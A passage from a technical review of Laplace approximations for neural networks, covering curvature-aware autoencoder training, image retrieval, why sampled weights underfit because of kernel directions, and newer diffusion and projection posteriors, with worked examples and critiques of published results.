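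In general, the settled precision matches the data term in Bayes' rule when γ equals the batch size divided by the number of training examples. For MNIST, with batches of 64 and 55,000 training images, this is about 0.0012. Miani and colleagues say in the main paper that they set γ to the learning rate, 0.001, but the supplement lists 0.0001. With γ at 0.0001, the settled precision includes each training image nearly twelve times if J^⊤J is a sum over the batch, or treats the whole dataset as only 10,000 images if J^⊤J is an average.

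For a diagonal H, one can go further and calculate the total output variance. Let g_i be the squared derivative of the outputs with respect to weight i, summed over pixels and averaged over the training images. With batches of B images and J^⊤J summed over the batch, the settled precision of that weight is Bg_i/γ. Under the linear approximation, the weight adds g_i times its variance to the average output variance, which comes to γ/B. The derivative g_i cancels, so every weight that affects the training outputs contributes equally, and P such weights give

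$$\text{average total output variance on the training images} = \frac{\gamma P}{B}$$

With a million weights, batches of 64 and γ = 0.0001, the total variance is 1.6 per image. With γ = 0.001, it is 16. The formula does not include the images, though they still determine how the variance is divided among pixels and how it differs from one image to another, so the method can produce informative patterns. But the overall level comes from a setting of the training program, which fits poorly with Miani and colleagues' principle that uncertainty should be derived.

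Their supplement compares the rule with two methods from 2017. Variational adaptive Newton adds γJ^⊤J at each step without forgetting, so its precision keeps growing. Noisy natural gradient uses (1 − γ)H + γJ^⊤J, which settles at G. The supplement also states that the variance under their own rule approaches zero as training continues, but this is true only of variational adaptive Newton. With a fixed γ, the variance under their rule levels off, and the main paper gives avoiding infinite precision as a reason for forgetting.

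The prior's contribution also shrinks, because the rule multiplies the initial precision by 1 − γ at every step. For most weights, new curvature replaces it. But some pixels at the edges of MNIST images are black in every training image, and in a fully connected encoder the weights attached to them have J = 0 throughout training. With γ = 0.0001, their precision falls from 1 to 0.007 after 50,000 steps, or about 58 passes through the data, and their standard deviation rises from 1 to 12. High uncertainty about these weights is reasonable, and it would help to flag an image with a bright edge. However, the amount of uncertainty depends on how long training lasted. In a post-hoc approximation, the precision can't fall below the prior precision α.

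### Tests on autoencoders

Training with curvature raised the AUROC of the output variance from 74% to 91% on the earlier OOD test, FashionMNIST against MNIST. Output variance had been the weakest of the three scores, and the other two, code variance and likelihood, did not change. Miani and colleagues write that their version outperforms existing models on likelihood, but it only equalled the plain autoencoder.

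The test with half-hidden digits gave clearer evidence of an improvement. The post-hoc completions of a digit had all looked alike, but the new version completed the same lower half in different ways, for example as a 5 or as a 3. Averaging a digit classifier's predictions over the completions gave the results below. The largest gap is the biggest difference between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

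| Completions from | Accuracy | Calibration error | Largest gap | Squared error of the completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain classifier) | 53% | 0.16 | 0.25 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 22% | 0.18 | 0.34 | 104.7 |
| Dropout | 45% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 106.1 |
| Post-hoc Laplace | 51% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 101.6 |
| Laplace during training | 53% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 99.6 |
| Ensemble of five | 53% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 96.2 |

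The new version matched the ensemble's calibration error while training only one network, though the ensemble's completions were closer to the true images. Neither was more accurate than the plain classifier, so the whole benefit came from changed confidence. Averaging over completions that disagree usually lowers confidence. Temperature scaling can lower the plain classifier's confidence without using any completions, so a comparison with it would have shown how much of the improvement from 0.16 to 0.12 required knowing which digits were possible.

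When the whole image is hidden, the same procedure generates images. Starting from noise, the network trained with curvature produced sharp images of several different digits.

To test classification from few labels, the researchers trained the autoencoder on unlabelled MNIST images, then picked between 1 and 100 labelled images per class. They encoded each labelled image 100 times with different sampled weights and classified new images by their nearest neighbors among the codes. Each labelled image therefore became a cloud of labelled points, which was wider where the encoder was less certain. With up to 20 labels per class, this method beat every other one they tried. The plain autoencoder matched it at about 100 labels and eventually did better with more. The five repetitions drew new labels but reused one trained network per method, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

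On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, the task was to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes from ten labelled examples. Overall accuracy was 74%, against 73% for the plain autoencoder, and Miani and colleagues report no significant difference. They point instead to particular attributes, such as heavy makeup (56% against 45%) and arched eyebrows (60% against 50%). With 40 attributes, a few such gaps could arise by chance, and several of the scores are close to random guessing. The results table also omits post-hoc Laplace, so it can't show what the new training contributed.

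Miani and colleagues state as a limitation that the gains are larger for overparameterized networks, which have many more weights than the data require. They suggest that the extra capacity helps the optimizer find a place where a Gaussian fits, and that the sampling noise compensates for the added flexibility. If so, a compact autoencoder would gain less from the method.

### Image retrieval

The follow-up by Warburg and colleagues compares the two ways of using curvature more broadly. It concerns *metric learning*, in which an encoder places images of the same thing close together and images of different things far apart. To search a collection, one encodes the query image and returns its nearest neighbors. The task needs only an encoder and reconstructs no pixels, so the uncertainty is about the position of the image's code.

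Training compares an image a with a positive p, which shows the same thing, and a negative n, which shows something else:

$$\tfrac12\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\max\bigl(0,\ m-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2\bigr)$$

The first term pulls a and p together. The second pushes a and n apart until their squared distance reaches the margin m. This second term has negative curvature, and so does the GGN, because the GGN avoids negative curvature only when the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Warburg and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest computes the curvature from the positive pairs alone. The one they adopted ignores the cross derivatives between the two images of a pair.

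They fitted a diagonal Gaussian to the last layer only and scaled every code to length 1. Each image then had a set of sampled codes on a sphere, and a wider scatter meant higher uncertainty. The table compares the two versions over five runs. Retrieval precision is the mean average precision among the five nearest neighbors.

| Familiar images | OOD images | Precision, post-hoc | Precision, during training | AUROC, post-hoc | AUROC, during training |
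|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.74 | 0.77 | 96 ± 2 | 98 ± 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50 ± 11 | 78 ± 4 |
| Birds | Cars | 0.52 | 0.48 | 56 ± 16 | 80 ± 3 |
| Faces | Birds | 0.68 | 0.71 | 65 ± 14 | 71 ± 22 |

On CIFAR-10, post-hoc Laplace was no better than chance at detecting images of house numbers. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.23, compared with 0.01 for the version trained with curvature. Training with curvature also improved the separation of birds from cars by much more than the variation between runs, but it lowered retrieval precision.

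Warburg and colleagues interpret the large post-hoc spreads as a sign of instability, which they attribute to different runs reaching minima with different curvature. The first three rows fit this explanation, but the last does not, because training with curvature had the larger spread there.

Other choices mattered at least as much. In a separate comparison on faces against birds, the AUROC of the version trained with curvature ranged from 23% to 78%, depending on how negative curvature and the scaling to length 1 were handled. The main results use the best variant from this comparison on the same pair of datasets, so the last row may overstate how well the method works. In another experiment on faces, raising the margin m from 0.1 to 0.7 barely changed retrieval precision, at 0.71 and 0.70, but cut the AUROC from 100% to 9%.

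They also varied the forgetting rate on faces. The last column gives the area under the *sparsification curve*, which plots retrieval precision as one discards the most uncertain queries. A larger area means that the uncertainty better predicts which queries will fail.

| Forgetting rate γ | Retrieval precision | AUROC | Area under the sparsification curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.41 |
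| 0.01 | 0.71 | 99% | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.72 | 100% | 0.48 |
| 0.0001 | 0.72 | 98% | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.72 | 87% | 0.51 |

Warburg and colleagues conclude that the method is rather robust to γ and recommend values between 0.0001 and 0.001. The method does seem robust for ranking images, but by the formula for the settled precision, the variances in the first and last rows should differ by a factor of about 10,000. Both uncertainty scores in the table depend only on the order of the uncertainties, so they can't be used to determine which of these scales is correct.

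The largest test was place recognition, where a robot has to find earlier photographs taken within 25 meters of its current view. The dataset has 1.6 million street images from 30 cities, and the test cities did not appear in training. On the harder of two test sets, training with curvature raised the area under the sparsification curve from 0.59 to 0.63, while precision among the top five retrieved images stayed the same. The most uncertain images were blurred, pointed at the pavement or showed mostly vegetation. High uncertainty makes sense for such images, but it applies to each image as a whole, and the only evidence for this pattern is a selection of the most extreme cases.

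### The cost of retraining

Using curvature during training gives up the main attraction of post-hoc Laplace, which is that it needs no retraining. Anyone with a pretrained network has to train again, which takes the original data and enough computing power, and then check the new network's accuracy.

Computing the curvature at every step also slows training. Even with a Gaussian over only the last layer, training took Warburg and colleagues 3 hours instead of 2.3 on faces and 30 minutes instead of 15 on birds. Prediction is no faster than with sampled post-hoc Laplace.

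For someone training an autoencoder from scratch, the extra time may well be worthwhile, especially if the alternative is an ensemble of five. The case for retraining an existing network is weaker, because these comparisons do not isolate the reason for the gains. Training with curvature both moves the center of the Gaussian and replaces the tuned prior precision with a running sum of curvature and a forgetting rate. Fitting an ordinary post-hoc Gaussian at the new weights would separate the two effects. If it performed as well as the running sum, that would support the view that ordinary training stops in the wrong place. If it performed badly, the width of the post-hoc Gaussian would more likely be the problem, and one could correct that without retraining.

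## Why sampled networks stop fitting the data, 2001 to 2024

Networks sampled from a Laplace approximation fitted data badly long before Miani and colleagues tried them on autoencoders. In 1992 MacKay avoided the problem by predicting with a first-order expansion of the network. Without the expansion, sampled networks seriously underfit, and the usual reference for this is Neil Lawrence's 2001 doctoral thesis. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues note in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) that these networks usually perform poorly even when the model is small.

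This is puzzling because the expansion is a third approximation, which one would expect to make the predictions worse. The method has already replaced the posterior with a Gaussian and the Hessian with the GGN.

### Shrinking the Gaussian

Some early fixes kept the sampling but made the Gaussian narrower. *Practical Bayesian Learning of Neural Networks via Adaptive Optimisation Methods* (2018) recommends tuning both the prior variance and the number of training examples, N, on held-out data. Setting N above its true value scales up the data's curvature, as if the network had seen more examples than it had. The sampled networks then fit the data better, but their spread no longer follows from the data and the prior.

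Hippolyt Ritter and colleagues, who brought Kronecker-factored curvature to the Laplace approximation in 2018, narrowed the Gaussian in a less obvious way. For one layer, let Q be the Kronecker factor built from the activations and S the one built from the sensitivities. The precision should be Q ⊗ S + αI, but they used

$$(Q+\sqrt{\alpha}\,I)\otimes(S+\sqrt{\alpha}\,I)$$

which is itself a Kronecker product and therefore convenient to invert. If q and s are eigenvalues of the two factors, the correct precision in the corresponding direction is qs + α, while this version, called *damping*, gives qs + √α(q + s) + α. With α = 1, q = 100 and s = 0, the precision rises from 1 to 101, so the variance in a direction without any curvature falls from 1 to about 0.01.

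Immer and colleagues concluded that this side effect was probably why Ritter's samples fitted well. They also showed that damping saves no significant computation, because computing the undamped inverse from the eigenvectors of Q and S takes about the same amount.

### Linearizing the network

Immer and colleagues compared these options on image classifiers using Kronecker-factored curvature, choosing α separately for each method. Lower is better in the last column, where assigning equal probability to all ten classes would score 2.30.

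| Prediction | FashionMNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 91.4% | 80.9% | 0.61 |
| Sampled Laplace | 84.4% | 21.7% | 2.11 |
| Sampled Laplace, damped | 91.2% | 80.8% | 0.59 |
| Linearized Laplace | 92.3% | 81.4% | 0.60 |

Sampling left the CIFAR-10 classifier barely working, and linearization restored it without damping. The badly fitting samples could still help detect unfamiliar images. Sampled Laplace raised the AUROC from 86.4% to 94.5% on FashionMNIST against MNIST, although its calibration error was 0.41, but lowered it from 79.2% to 68.9% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

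In tests on eight small classification datasets, sampled Laplace had the worst likelihood on every one. Linearized Laplace had a better likelihood than the trained network on only three.

The argument for linearization starts with the GGN, which is the exact Hessian of the linearized model's loss because that model's outputs are linear in the weights. For squared error, this loss is also quadratic, so if training has reached a minimum, the Gaussian built from the full GGN is the linearized model's exact posterior. For a classifier, the Gaussian is still an approximation because H_n changes with the outputs.

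On this view, sampled Laplace draws weights that are plausible for the linearized model but uses them in the original network. Immer and colleagues conclude that the mistake is in the prediction step, not in the Gaussian.

They illustrate this with a classifier whose output before the logistic function is 5·tanh(wx + b). The label changes from 0 to 1 near x = 0, so the slope w should be positive, and the true posterior gives negative slopes almost no probability. The Gaussian is symmetric around the trained slope and extends below zero. When a sampled w is negative, the original network's predictions are reversed, whereas the linearized model extrapolates from its behavior near the trained weights and still predicts sensibly.

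This explains why the linearized predictions are reasonable, but gives no general reason why sampled ones should be so much worse. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) still described the benefit of linearization as an open problem. Its explanation concerns the kernel directions and can be worked through with two weights.

### Two weights and a hundred observations

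Take f(x) = w₁w₂x, with 100 observations at x = 1, each with the target 1.01. The noise variance is 1 and α = 1. The negative log posterior is

$$L(w_1,w_2) = 50\,(1.01-w_1w_2)^2+\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

Its derivative with respect to w₁ is −100(1.01 − w₁w₂)w₂ + w₁. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 this is −1 + 1 = 0, and the other derivative is zero by symmetry. The MAP estimate is (1, 1), with an output of 1 at x = 1. (The point (−1, −1) is an equally good peak.)

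The Jacobian at x = 1 is (w₂, w₁) = (1, 1). The hundred observations contribute 100 to every entry of the GGN, and the prior adds 1 on the diagonal:

$$A_{\text{GGN}}=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix}$$

In the direction where both weights increase equally, the curvature is 201, so the variance is 1/201. Increasing one weight and decreasing the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged to first order. This is a kernel direction, so it keeps the full prior variance of 1.

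A step of length b in the kernel direction takes the weights to 1 + b/√2 and 1 − b/√2. The linearized output is still 1. The original network's output is

$$\left(1+\frac{b}{\sqrt2}\right)\left(1-\frac{b}{\sqrt2}\right)=1-\frac{b^2}{2}$$

A step of one standard deviation halves the output, and a step of two makes it −1. About one draw in six gives a negative output, although all one hundred observations were 1.01.

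The off-diagonal entries of the exact Hessian are 99 instead of 100 because each prediction is 0.01 too low, and these errors sum to −1 over the 100 observations. The Hessian's curvature in the kernel direction is 2, which reduces the variance there to 1/2.

| Source of the weights | Prediction | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian from the GGN | Linearized | 1.00 ± 0.10 |
| Gaussian from the GGN | Sampled | 0.50 ± 0.71 |
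| Gaussian from the exact Hessian | Sampled | 0.75 ± 0.37 |
| Gaussian from the GGN's diagonal | Linearized | 1.00 ± 0.14 |
| Gaussian from the GGN's diagonal | Sampled | 1.00 ± 0.14 |
| Exact posterior | Original network | 1.00 ± 0.10 |

Linearized Laplace agrees with the exact posterior to two decimal places. Sampling weights from the same Gaussian gives an output with half the correct mean and about seven times the correct standard deviation.

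The exact Hessian helps, but not enough, because higher-order terms in the loss also matter. Along the kernel direction, the loss with the prior included is b² + 12.5b⁴ plus a constant. The Gaussian from the exact Hessian includes only the b² term, although the b⁴ term is already larger at b = 0.3. On this line, the true posterior has a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.71 for that Gaussian and 1 for the one from the GGN.

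If the weights follow the curve w₁w₂ = 1, they can move a long way without changing the output, for example from (1, 1) to (2, ½). The kernel direction is only the tangent to this curve at the trained weights. The Gaussian's long axis lies along this tangent, so its draws leave the curve.

### Kernel directions in large networks

Roy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to networks of any size. Let u_i be the eigenvectors of the GGN and λ_i their curvatures. The covariance splits into two parts:

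$$\Sigma=\sum_{\lambda_i>0}\frac{u_iu_i^\top}{\lambda_i+\alpha}+\frac1\alpha\sum_{\lambda_i=0}u_iu_i^\top$$

Every draw from the Gaussian is therefore the trained weights plus a step in the directions with curvature and a step s in the kernel directions. The data limit the size of the first step, but the prior alone determines the size of s.

On the training inputs J(x)s = 0, so s has no effect on the linearized model. In the original network, s does have an effect, which begins with the second-order term:

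$$f_{\theta^*+s}(x)\approx f_{\theta^*}(x)+\tfrac12\,s^\top\,\nabla^2f_{\theta^*}(x)\,s$$

Let κ_i be the curvatures of the output itself within the kernel directions. To this order, s shifts the average output by Σκ_i/(2α) and adds Σκ_i²/(2α²) to the output's variance. In the two-weight example, the only such curvature is −1, so the average shifts by −0.5 and the variance increases by 0.5.

Curvatures of opposite sign cancel in the average output, but both add to its variance. Ten thousand kernel directions, half with κ = 0.01 and half with κ = −0.01, would leave the average output unchanged but still add a variance of 0.5. This may be why the autoencoders of Miani and colleagues produced bad individual reconstructions that averaged to good ones, though the formula holds only for steps short enough that the higher-order terms are negligible.

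The formula also shows that raising α to correct the fit shrinks the variance in kernel directions. In the example, keeping the trained weights and setting α = 100 gives a sampled output of 1.00 ± 0.08, which fits the data well, but the kernel direction's variance falls from 1 to 0.01. In a larger network, much of the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs comes from the variance in such directions. Roy and colleagues remark that a high prior precision is known to reduce underfitting but shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero.

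Last-layer Laplace avoids this conflict. The outputs are linear in the last layer's weights, so a kernel step of any length does not change the outputs on the training data. Roy and colleagues suggest more generally that cruder approximations often do well because they treat fewer weights as uncertain, which leaves fewer kernel directions that can cause underfitting. This is consistent with Daxberger and colleagues, who found that last-layer versions underfit less.

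### Evidence for the explanation

The most direct evidence comes from Roy and colleagues, who plotted the uncertainty from the kernel directions separately from the uncertainty from the other directions. They fitted a sine curve with a network small enough to compute the GGN exactly, with two hidden layers of ten units. When they used the original network, the kernel directions produced the high uncertainty at the training data. A small convolutional classifier for two overlapping clusters showed the same pattern.

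They also tested whether a smaller kernel reduces underfitting. They built the GGN of a small MNIST classifier from different-sized subsets of the training images. With more images, the GGN had a higher rank and the sampled networks had higher training accuracy.

This trend agrees with the explanation but could have another cause. Adding images to the GGN also narrows the Gaussian in directions that already had curvature, without widening it in any direction, and that alone might have improved the samples. A cleaner test for this classifier would keep the same GGN and remove the kernel step from each draw, like the separation on the sine curve.

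More data also cannot remove every kernel direction. In the two-weight example, an observation at any other x has the Jacobian (x, x), which is a multiple of (1, 1), so the rank stays at one. In a ReLU network, each active hidden unit adds at least one kernel direction of this kind, because scaling up the weights entering the unit and scaling down those leaving it by the same factor doesn't change the outputs.

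On standard image datasets, there was a large difference between predicting with sampled Laplace and with linearized Laplace. Roy and colleagues chose α for the sampled version and used the same value for the linearized one.

| Trained on | Trained network | Sampled Laplace | Linearized Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 15.7% | 93.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4% | 9.8% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 71.7% | 86.3% |

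Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The CIFAR-10 result looks better only because getting usable samples there required a large α.

Linearized Laplace also lost four to six percentage points of accuracy compared with the trained networks. This may be partly because accuracy was measured on test images. A kernel step leaves the linearized outputs unchanged on the training images, but it can change them on any other image.

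The theory doesn't strictly cover these networks. It assumes at least as many weights as training outputs, but the MNIST classifier had 44,000 weights and 600,000 training outputs, ten for each of 60,000 images. Such a network may have few exact kernel directions. However, its GGN is dominated by its leading eigenvalues, and a direction whose curvature is far below α gets nearly the full prior variance, so sampling along it can also stop the network from fitting the data.

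Computing only the leading directions of the GGN increases the number of directions that are given the prior variance. Roy and colleagues found the leading directions with 2,000 steps of the Lanczos algorithm and assigned the prior variance to the rest, which for the MNIST classifier means at least 42,000 dimensions. They ran this many steps to make the reconstruction of the GGN very accurate. But omitting curvature is harmless only if the curvature is small compared with α, and an error that is small compared with the largest eigenvalues might not be small compared with α.

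### Underfitting without a kernel

Roy and colleagues write that researchers have observed underfitting only in overparameterized models. This conflicts with what Bergamin and colleagues say about small models, and with one of their examples.

Their example is a logistic regression on two classes that a straight line can separate. They fixed the constant term after training and applied the Laplace approximation to the other two weights. The resulting Gaussian extended into regions where the true posterior is almost zero, and weights drawn from those regions classified the data poorly.

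The failure here comes from the logistic loss, which is lopsided when the classes are separable. Larger weights in the right direction barely change the loss, while weights in the wrong direction misclassify many points. The flat side makes the curvature at the posterior's peak small, so the symmetric Gaussian spreads just as far on the steep side. This can happen without a kernel direction, and linearization cannot help because the model's output is already linear in its weights.

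Immer's tanh classifier has a similar problem because its data leave the slope uncertain in one direction but rule out negative values. Kernel directions are therefore only one cause of bad samples, though probably the most important one in large networks. A Gaussian can also be too wide in directions that do affect the training outputs.

### The same function with other weights

Kernel directions also make the Gaussian depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights the optimizer happens to find. Roy and colleagues use a ReLU network with two weights:

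$$f(x)=w_1\max(0,w_2x)=\frac{w_1}{c}\max(0,c\,w_2x)\qquad\text{for any }c>0$$

Dividing the first weight by a positive number c and multiplying the second by c leaves the function unchanged at every input, including those outside the training set, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. The Jacobian does change, since the derivative with respect to the first weight is multiplied by c and the derivative with respect to the second is divided by c. The GGN therefore changes while αI stays the same, so the covariance computed from their sum is no longer equivalent to the original one.

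For positive weights and inputs, this network computes w₁w₂x, so the earlier example can show the size of the effect. Suppose training had ended at (5, 0.2) instead of (1, 1). The output at x = 1 is still 1, but the Jacobian is now (0.2, 5), so its kernel lies almost along the first weight's axis.

The weight settings (1, 1) and (5, 0.2) give the same function. With the same 100 observations, the linearized output is 1.00 ± 0.10 at both settings, while the sampled output is 0.50 ± 0.71 at (1, 1) and 0.96 ± 0.12 at (5, 0.2). So only the sampled predictions depend on which of these weights the optimizer reached.

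Linearization does not completely remove this dependence. With one observation instead of a hundred, the linearized variance is 0.67 at (1, 1) but 0.96 at (5, 0.2), because the prior matters more. Antorán and colleagues dealt with the corresponding problem in normalized networks by giving each group of weights its own prior precision.

Roy and colleagues say the true posterior gives a function the same density whatever weights represent it. This holds for the likelihood but not for a Gaussian prior, which gives a much higher density to (1, 1) than to (5, 0.2). The exact posterior still avoids the problem, because it covers all equivalent weights at once and doesn't depend on where training stopped. Weight decay would also have moved the weights towards (1, 1), but Miani and colleagues trained their autoencoders without it.

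### What this implies for autoencoders

Roy and colleagues did not test autoencoders, so applying their explanation to the variance images is an inference. In the two-weight example, about 98% of the sampled variance comes from the kernel direction, in which the data had no first-order effect on the weights. If the same happens in an autoencoder, most of the variance in a pixel reflects the network's nonlinear response to large weight changes that the training images did not constrain. The variance image can then show a visible pattern, but there is no reason to expect it to match the stroke that separates a 4 from a 9.

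The explanation applies most directly to Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC), whose samples had nearly forty times the total variance of those from the exact diagonal. KFAC keeps the correlations within a layer and so preserves many of its flat directions. Suppose two hidden units always have the value 1 on the training images, and the output is their weighted sum. With 100 observations, unit noise and α = 1, KFAC gives the difference between the two weights its full prior variance. That difference has no effect on the output while the hidden values are equal, but sampling also changes the earlier layers. If the hidden values become 1.2 and 0.8, uncertainty in the difference adds a standard deviation of 0.28 to the output. Diagonal curvature adds only 0.03, because it gives each weight a small variance.

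This would also explain why the autoencoder results differ from those for classifiers, where Daxberger and colleagues found KFAC clearly better than diagonal curvature. Their default predictions were linearized, and long steps in flat directions do little harm to a linearized model. With linearized predictions, the full GGN also beat its diagonal on all eight small datasets in Immer's tests. Keeping correlations between weights seems to help linearized predictions but can harm sampled ones.

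Diagonal curvature causes a separate problem by making the variance too large in directions that do affect the training outputs. Under the linear approximation with unit noise, the output variance summed over the training data is at most the rank of the GGN with the full matrix, but it can approach the number of weights with the diagonal. The sums are 1.0 and 2.0 in the two-weight example, and the gap can be much larger in a network with far more weights than training outputs. Roy and colleagues report that diagonal Laplace also needs a high prior precision to avoid severe underfitting, and that it then often becomes almost deterministic. Because Miani and colleagues used diagonal curvature for their other post-hoc experiments, kernel directions can't fully explain the variance images.

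Linearizing the autoencoder would prevent long kernel steps from damaging its output on the training images. This doesn't require storing the Jacobian, since a program can compute J(x)(θ − θ*) for each draw in a single forward pass. However, the linearized reconstructions form a Gaussian around the trained network's reconstruction, so for every draw that darkens a stroke, an equally probable one lightens it by the same amount. The model therefore cannot complete a half-hidden digit sometimes as a 5 and sometimes as a 3 without also producing the blurred images in between.

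## Posteriors that respect what the network computes, 2023 to 2026

Linearized Laplace preserves the training outputs by replacing the network with a simpler model, which cannot switch between distinct reconstructions such as a 5 and a 3. From 2023, researchers tried to fix the weight samples instead. Some curved the path from the trained weights to each sample so that the original network would still fit the data. Others removed part of the Gaussian. None of these methods requires retraining, although some take more computation than training did.

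### Bending the samples along the loss surface

Riemannian Laplace, which Bergamin and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats the loss as a landscape whose height at θ is the negative log posterior L(θ). The method draws a step from the usual Gaussian but uses it as a starting velocity. The weights then travel for one unit of time along a geodesic, the straightest possible path on the surface, and the place where they arrive is the sample. On a surface of this form, the path obeys

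$$\ddot\theta = -\,\frac{\dot\theta^\top\,\nabla^2L(\theta)\,\dot\theta}{1+\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2}\;\nabla L(\theta)$$

where each dot stands for a derivative with respect to time. The gradient is zero at the trained weights, so the path starts out straight. Once the loss begins to curve upwards along the path, the acceleration points downhill.

The two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x shows the effect. Its training data are a hundred observations of 1.01 at x = 1, and its trained weights are (1, 1). A straight step of length 0.3 in the kernel direction moves the weights to (1.21, 0.79) and lowers the output at x = 1 from 1 to 0.955. From there, the loss falls fastest if both weights increase, so the geodesic turns back towards the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where the output is 1 again.

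Roy and colleagues report that the method improves the fit on a range of tasks. However, each draw requires solving the differential equation numerically, and each evaluation of the equation needs a gradient and a Hessian–vector product over the training data.

### A random walk that recomputes the curvature

Roy and colleagues proposed taking many short random steps instead of the single long step of ordinary Laplace. They recompute the GGN after every step, so that the kernel directions change as the weights move. With a fixed covariance Σ, splitting the step would change nothing, because T independent steps with covariance Σ/T add up to one step with covariance Σ.

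A walk that uses only kernel directions should stay among weights that give the same training outputs. The exact continuous walk provably has zero output variance on the training data. At a new input, the variance is positive if the walk can reach weights that give different outputs there.

Even short steps move the weights off the curve. In the two-weight example, a step of length b along the tangent multiplies the output by 1 − b²/(w₁² + w₂²), so every step lowers it a little. Twenty steps with variance 1/20 each lower the average output to about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for one long step. The spread is much smaller, but the average is still wrong. The full equation for the walk has a correction term that removes this drift. Roy and colleagues omit the term because it takes too much computation, and they cite a proof that the resulting error is bounded.

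The drift along kernel directions did not affect their image experiments, because the version they tested there takes no kernel steps at all. With T steps, each update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\,U_t\,(\Lambda_t+\alpha I)^{-1/2}\,\varepsilon_t$$

where U_t holds the leading eigenvectors of the GGN at θ_t, Λ_t holds their curvatures, and ε_t is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Every other direction stays untouched, whereas their versions of sampled and linearized Laplace give those directions the full prior variance.

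They describe the extra running time as a constant factor, but the factor is large. On MNIST they took 20 draws with a step size of 0.05, so each draw needed 20 steps to cover one unit of time. The program therefore runs the Lanczos algorithm up to 400 times, while ordinary Laplace runs it once.

### The benchmark comparison

The table compares the three Laplace methods with the trained network alone. All values are percentages. The last three rows give the AUROC for telling the training dataset from another dataset.

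| Test | Sampled Laplace | Linearized Laplace | Diffusion | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MNIST | 14.6 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Accuracy, FashionMNIST | 9.8 | 86.2 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 71.7 | 86.3 | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| AUROC, MNIST against FashionMNIST | 50.0 | 75.8 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| AUROC, FashionMNIST against MNIST | 49.5 | 62.5 | 75.9 | 75.7 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 59.9 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 87.8 |

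The diffusion clearly repairs the samples. But the results in the last column, from the paper's appendix, are about as good or better without any weight uncertainty. In another appendix experiment, the diffusion reaches 88.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is further below the trained network. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the diffusion avoids underfitting, but not that its uncertainty adds much to the network's own confidence.

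The comparison with linearized Laplace is also uneven, because all three Laplace methods used the α that worked best for sampled Laplace. The diffusion differs from sampled Laplace in two ways, recomputing the curvature and dropping the kernel steps. In the two-weight example, dropping the kernel step is enough, since a single step in the remaining direction gives an output of 1.00 ± 0.10, the same as the exact posterior. Testing a one-step version without kernel directions would have shown how much recomputing the curvature contributes on real networks.

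Some of the other published scores cannot be right. The main results list a negative log-likelihood of 0.001 for the diffusion on FashionMNIST, with 90.6% accuracy. When a classifier mislabels an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the negative log-likelihood for that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. With 9.4% of the images mislabeled, the average must be at least 0.065. The appendix lists 0.275 for the same experiment, which is plausible.

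The calibration errors have a similar problem. Roy and colleagues conclude that the diffusion is best calibrated, but on CIFAR-10 sampled Laplace has the lowest published value, at 0.22, compared with 0.26 for the diffusion and 0.34 for linearized Laplace. An ECE also can't exceed one minus the average confidence plus one minus the accuracy. For linearized Laplace on CIFAR-10, these terms are 0.049 and 0.137, so the ECE is at most 0.186, well below the published 0.34. Four of the nine published values break this limit, so they must measure something other than the standard ECE.

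Comparing average confidence with accuracy is rougher but more reliable. On CIFAR-10, confidence exceeds accuracy by 13 percentage points for sampled Laplace, 9 for linearized Laplace and 5 for the diffusion. This reverses the apparent advantage of sampled Laplace, though the average gap can also be small because overconfidence on some inputs cancels underconfidence on others.

### A posterior made only of kernel directions

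Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, took the opposite approach and kept only the kernel directions. Their *projection posterior* is

$$\theta\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\theta^*,\ \tfrac1\alpha\,(I-P_G)\right)$$

where P_G is the matrix that projects any change of weights onto the directions in which the GGN has curvature. Multiplying a random vector by I − P_G removes those components and leaves a step s in the kernel.

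This does not contradict the finding that kernel steps ruin samples, because Miani and colleagues make their predictions with the linearized network, and kernel steps do not change that network's outputs on the training data.

The two-weight example shows what happens to the training output under each combination.

| Method | Directions varied | Network used for prediction | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
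| Sampled Laplace | All | Original | 0.50 ± 0.71 |
| Linearized Laplace | All | Linearized | 1.00 ± 0.10 |
| Diffusion, as tested on images | Those with curvature | Original | 1.00 ± 0.10 |
| Kernel steps without linearization | Kernel only | Original | 0.50 ± 0.71 |
| Projection posterior | Kernel only | Linearized | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

A useful posterior also has to be uncertain in the right places away from the training data. In the earlier model with ten observations at x = −1, ten at x = 1 and none between them, the outputs are linear in the weights, so linearization makes no difference and the curvature never changes. The output variances are as follows:

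| Method | At the clusters | In the gap, x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace with the full covariance | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Diffusion without kernel steps | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Projection posterior | 0 | 0.33 |

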